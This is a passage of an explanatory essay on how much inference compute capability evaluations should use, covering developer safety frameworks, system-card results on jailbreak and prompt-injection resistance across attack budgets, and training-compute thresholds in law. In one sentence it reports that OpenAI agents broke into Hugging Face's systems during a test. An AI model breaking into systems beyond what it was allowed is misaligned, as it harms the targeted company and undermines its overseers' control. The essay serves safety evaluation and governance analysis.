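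Brown replied that the critics were missing the real problem. He said anyone willing to build a scaffold using even more inference compute could already get abilities well beyond Deep Think's. Developers had written most of their safety frameworks around 2023, before extra inference compute made much difference. He proposed that they estimate what a model could do with, for example, $1,000 of inference and a very good scaffold. He argued that if they had done this for Gemini 3 Pro, releasing Deep Think would have changed little except to give casual users easier access to a good scaffold.

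Mowshowitz considered that exception important. Much of the difficulty of using more compute lies in working out how to use it well, so a product that does this for anyone willing to spend $1,000 on an answer makes a dangerous ability easier to reach. At the time, he thought Deep Think was only a new scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro. He reasoned that if outsiders could already build an equally good scaffold, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one at release, and that if they could not, the new scaffold needed its own tests.

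The upgrade turned out to run on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, more than twice the score of Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model accounted for a gain of at least 38 points, and Deep Think added 7.5. Brown's general argument still holds, but this release was a poor example of it, because testing Gemini 3 Pro with more compute would not have shown what Gemini 3.1 Pro could do.

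Google published its safety results later that month in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026). It had run a full evaluation focused on Deep Think and tested cyber ability with and without the mode. After accounting for inference costs, the model did considerably worse on the cyber tests with Deep Think than without it. Even with a lot of inference compute, Deep Think did not seem to make the model more capable.

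The first finding matters for an attacker with a fixed budget, who would get more from the ordinary mode, and the second for one who can afford either mode. The comparison comes close to the kind of test Brown had asked for, and the result was reassuring. But the card gives no token counts or prices, so readers cannot tell how much compute Google used in its tests.

### Costly abilities as early warnings

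Tests at high budgets can be useful even if almost no attacker could afford to spend as much. Brown, like Cottier, argues that these tests show which abilities will soon be cheap. An ability that costs $1 million to use today might cost $100 next year, so developers and governments that find it now have time to prepare.

Brown's example assumes a 10,000-fold fall in cost in one year. Epoch AI and Ruiloba Portilla estimate median falls of 50-fold and 73-fold per year, and at either rate a 10,000-fold fall would take a little over two years. It would take about four years at the slowest rate Epoch AI found, and about a year and four months at the fastest. These rates come from general benchmarks, so dangerous abilities may become cheaper at a different pace. A slower fall would strengthen Brown's argument in one respect, because it would leave more time to prepare.

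Ord makes a similar point about the first systems that match human workers. If they are expensive to run, researchers could study them, and show them to world leaders, before they transform society. Developers could also deploy fewer copies. If each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once.

An early warning of this kind doesn't require a whole test suite, because a single success shows that an ability exists, though a failure at $1 million is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent. The warning also comes too late to protect against a government that can already pay the full price.

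### What the safety frameworks require

In its framework, OpenAI asks evaluators to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of the AI system. They should test a version that almost never refuses, at its highest-capability settings and with the best available scaffolds. OpenAI treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on capability, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving.

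The chapter on measuring capabilities gives demanding instructions, but it does not set a token, time or spending budget. Using a model's highest reasoning setting does not guarantee a high budget, because an evaluator could choose that setting, use an excellent scaffold and still stop every run at 2 million tokens.

The reference to an adversary does not fill this gap, because the cyber thresholds do not specify an adversary, and one with $10 million calls for a larger test than one with $100. The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons refers to "novice" actors, meaning people with basic technical training in a relevant field, but it does not specify how much money they have.

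OpenAI does consider cost when deciding which risks to track. One requirement is that the harm be new, meaning that the same kind of actor could not have caused it at the same scale, or for the same cost, with tools from before frontier AI. By this standard, an attack that used to cost $5 million and now costs $5,000 could count as a new risk. OpenAI could apply the same reasoning to its thresholds, but the text does not require it to.

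The framework can also require a new assessment for significant new features that make the existing safety reports out of date, or for an agent that goes substantially beyond earlier systems. A mode like Deep Think could therefore require new tests even if the underlying model had not changed.

OpenAI last updated this version of the framework in April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI promises a revision that will better reflect what future models can do and where they operate. The changes it describes concern monitoring, alignment and security, with no mention of how much inference compute to use in capability tests.

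Google DeepMind's cyber risk modeling focuses on how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. The measured risk therefore depends partly on the price of inference. If an attack takes $100,000 of specialist labor and a model can do the same work for $20,000 of inference, the model cuts the cost by 80%. If the model needs $150,000 of inference, it does not cut the cost at all. The weakness of this approach is that even at $150,000, the model could help attackers who have money but cannot find a willing specialist.

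Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk. The company also sets a lower alert threshold for each level. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. The gap between the two is a safety buffer that allows for progress between tests. If the company tests at a low budget, the buffer must also cover what the current model could do with more compute. A jump like the one in AISI's hypothetical, from 5% to 30%, could use up much of the buffer before any new model arrived.

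Anthropic's framework is voluntary, as the company said when it announced a rewritten version in February (Anthropic, 2026). The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centers on Risk Reports and sets procedures for external reviewers, including when they see a report and what access they get. Outside review lets someone other than the developer ask whether the test budgets were realistic.

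### What system cards report

Developers already vary the budget in some tests of their safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) as the attacker makes more attempts. The attacking system can read each answer and change its approach. When the attacker has a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

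Small differences between models can become large when attackers try many times. In a separate test, OpenAI measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Astra raised the defense's average success rate from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, a model with the lower rate would withstand 100 attacks in a row about 2% of the time, and one with the higher rate about 81%. Real attacks are not independent, and some work much better than others, so measuring resistance directly at several budgets is more useful than this kind of calculation.

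Google compared the capability of Gemini 3.1 Pro at two levels of compute, with and without Deep Think. But two modes are too few to show how capability changes with compute, and without token counts, an evaluator cannot place them on a capability curve. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time so that readers can distinguish a weak model from a restrictive test.

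An attacker who uses a developer's own service has to get past the safeguards, which may take many attempts, and then pay for the compute that the attack needs. A system card that reported separate curves for the attempts and the compute would show whether a model is hard to misuse because its safeguards hold, because the attack is expensive, or because the model isn't capable enough.

### The case against testing at very high budgets

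A wealthy attacker, such as a government with $10 million, can hire specialists or buy what it needs. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that undisclosed software flaws sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so $10 million would buy 100 to 200 of them. If a model needed $1 million of inference to find one, it would add little to what such a buyer could already do. This is a good reason to compare the model with the attacker's alternatives, but a weaker one if the model works faster than specialists or can attack many targets at once, because experienced people are scarce even for a government.

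High costs also limit misuse by everyone else. Ord argues that when performance depends on expensive inference, publishing a model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, becomes less dangerous because users still have to pay to run it. The same applies to anyone who steals them. Brown agrees that weights become less important relative to inference capacity but says securing them still matters enormously. The cost of running a stolen model may not stop a state that already has the chips, and such a state can also remove the developer's safeguards.

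The cost of an attack protects the public only while it stays high, and it may be low from the start. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution to Zero Energy cost $168, so a $10 million test would have added little to the case for strong safeguards on that model.

Wider testing takes time as well as money. For example, requiring a month-long run before release delays it by at least a month. The delay also has a drawback for safety, because defenders have to wait for a model that could help them find and fix flaws in their own systems.

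OpenAI has recently accepted delays of several weeks to improve its safeguards, though not to run longer tests. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It also delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model. When it released Astra, it planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first.

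Restricting access in this way could reduce how long testing delays a release. A developer could first test at budgets that ordinary users can afford, release the model with its most dangerous abilities restricted, and continue the long runs before widening access. But this doesn't address risks inside the company, where employees and other AI systems may use a model for weeks before its release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold, so if testing reveals this late, the safeguards could already be overdue.

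### Legal thresholds based on training compute

Governments have used training compute, measured in FLOP (basic arithmetic operations), to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order from 2023, since revoked, had one of 10²⁶. Such thresholds are attractive because regulators can apply them before anyone has tested the model. They also exempt the great majority of models.

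Ord argued in February 2025 that inference scaling threatens this approach, because a model below the threshold could perform like one above it if users spent enough on inference. He offered a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten:

$$\text{effective OOMs} = \text{OOMs of pre-training} + 0.7 \times \text{OOMs of inference}.$$

If a model was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and its users give it 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would then perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, well above both thresholds. People might use that much compute only on a few important tasks, but those could be the tasks that matter in a safety assessment.

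Regulators could try to add inference compute to the threshold. Ord sees a serious problem with this because the threshold would then depend on how people use a model and not just on the model itself. He suggests two thresholds as a partial remedy. The rules would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, if their developers had trained them further to benefit from large amounts of inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

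Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to Ord in August 2026. His conclusions are not necessarily MIRI's. The team has a strong interest in the question because it has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require oversight of those above 10²².

In his data, extra inference could partly replace training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 inference tokens, and models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either figure is broadly consistent with Ord's rule that offsetting a tenfold reduction in training takes about 27 times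 more inference.

Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree mainly about how far inference compute can substitute for training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores leveled off or fell beyond some number of tokens in every period he examined, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget. He concludes that these findings slightly weaken Ord's worry that inference could make a 10²⁴ FLOP model perform like a 10²⁷ FLOP one, but that the effect on capabilities still matters. He thinks training-compute thresholds remain useful, but that regulators should allow for possible gains from inference when setting them.

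A comparison of two OpenAI models released on the same day supports part of this. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, was trained with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every inference budget. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents.

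The evidence for a ceiling is weaker. Most of the analysis compares different models, and those with more training compute may also be newer or better designed. The benchmarks consist largely of exam questions and other short tasks, where a plateau is less surprising. On AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Ord acknowledged in 2025 that many techniques hit plateaus, but he expected developers to keep pushing them back. In Ruiloba Portilla's own data, scores peak at higher token counts over time on most benchmarks.

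Developers can also use inference compute during training. They can let a model work on problems for a long time, keep its best answers and train a new model to produce similar answers with less compute. If they repeat the process, each model could help to train a better one of similar size. Ruiloba Portilla finds that conditions favor this, because inference is getting cheaper and developers are building models that are cheaper to run, but he cannot tell from his data whether anyone is doing it successfully. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that heavy use of inference in training could give policymakers less insight into the most advanced models. It also predicts that training-compute thresholds will become less useful for triggering scrutiny as AI performance depends more on inference.

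A training-compute threshold can help regulators decide which models to examine, but they cannot use it to determine which of those are dangerous. OpenAI now keeps the two questions partly separate. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with its legal duties, including those under the EU AI Act, depends on legal compute thresholds, while its *Preparedness Framework* does not. Lowering a legal threshold would cover more of the models that become dangerous only with a lot of inference, but it would also increase the number of models to assess, and each would need tests at more than one budget.
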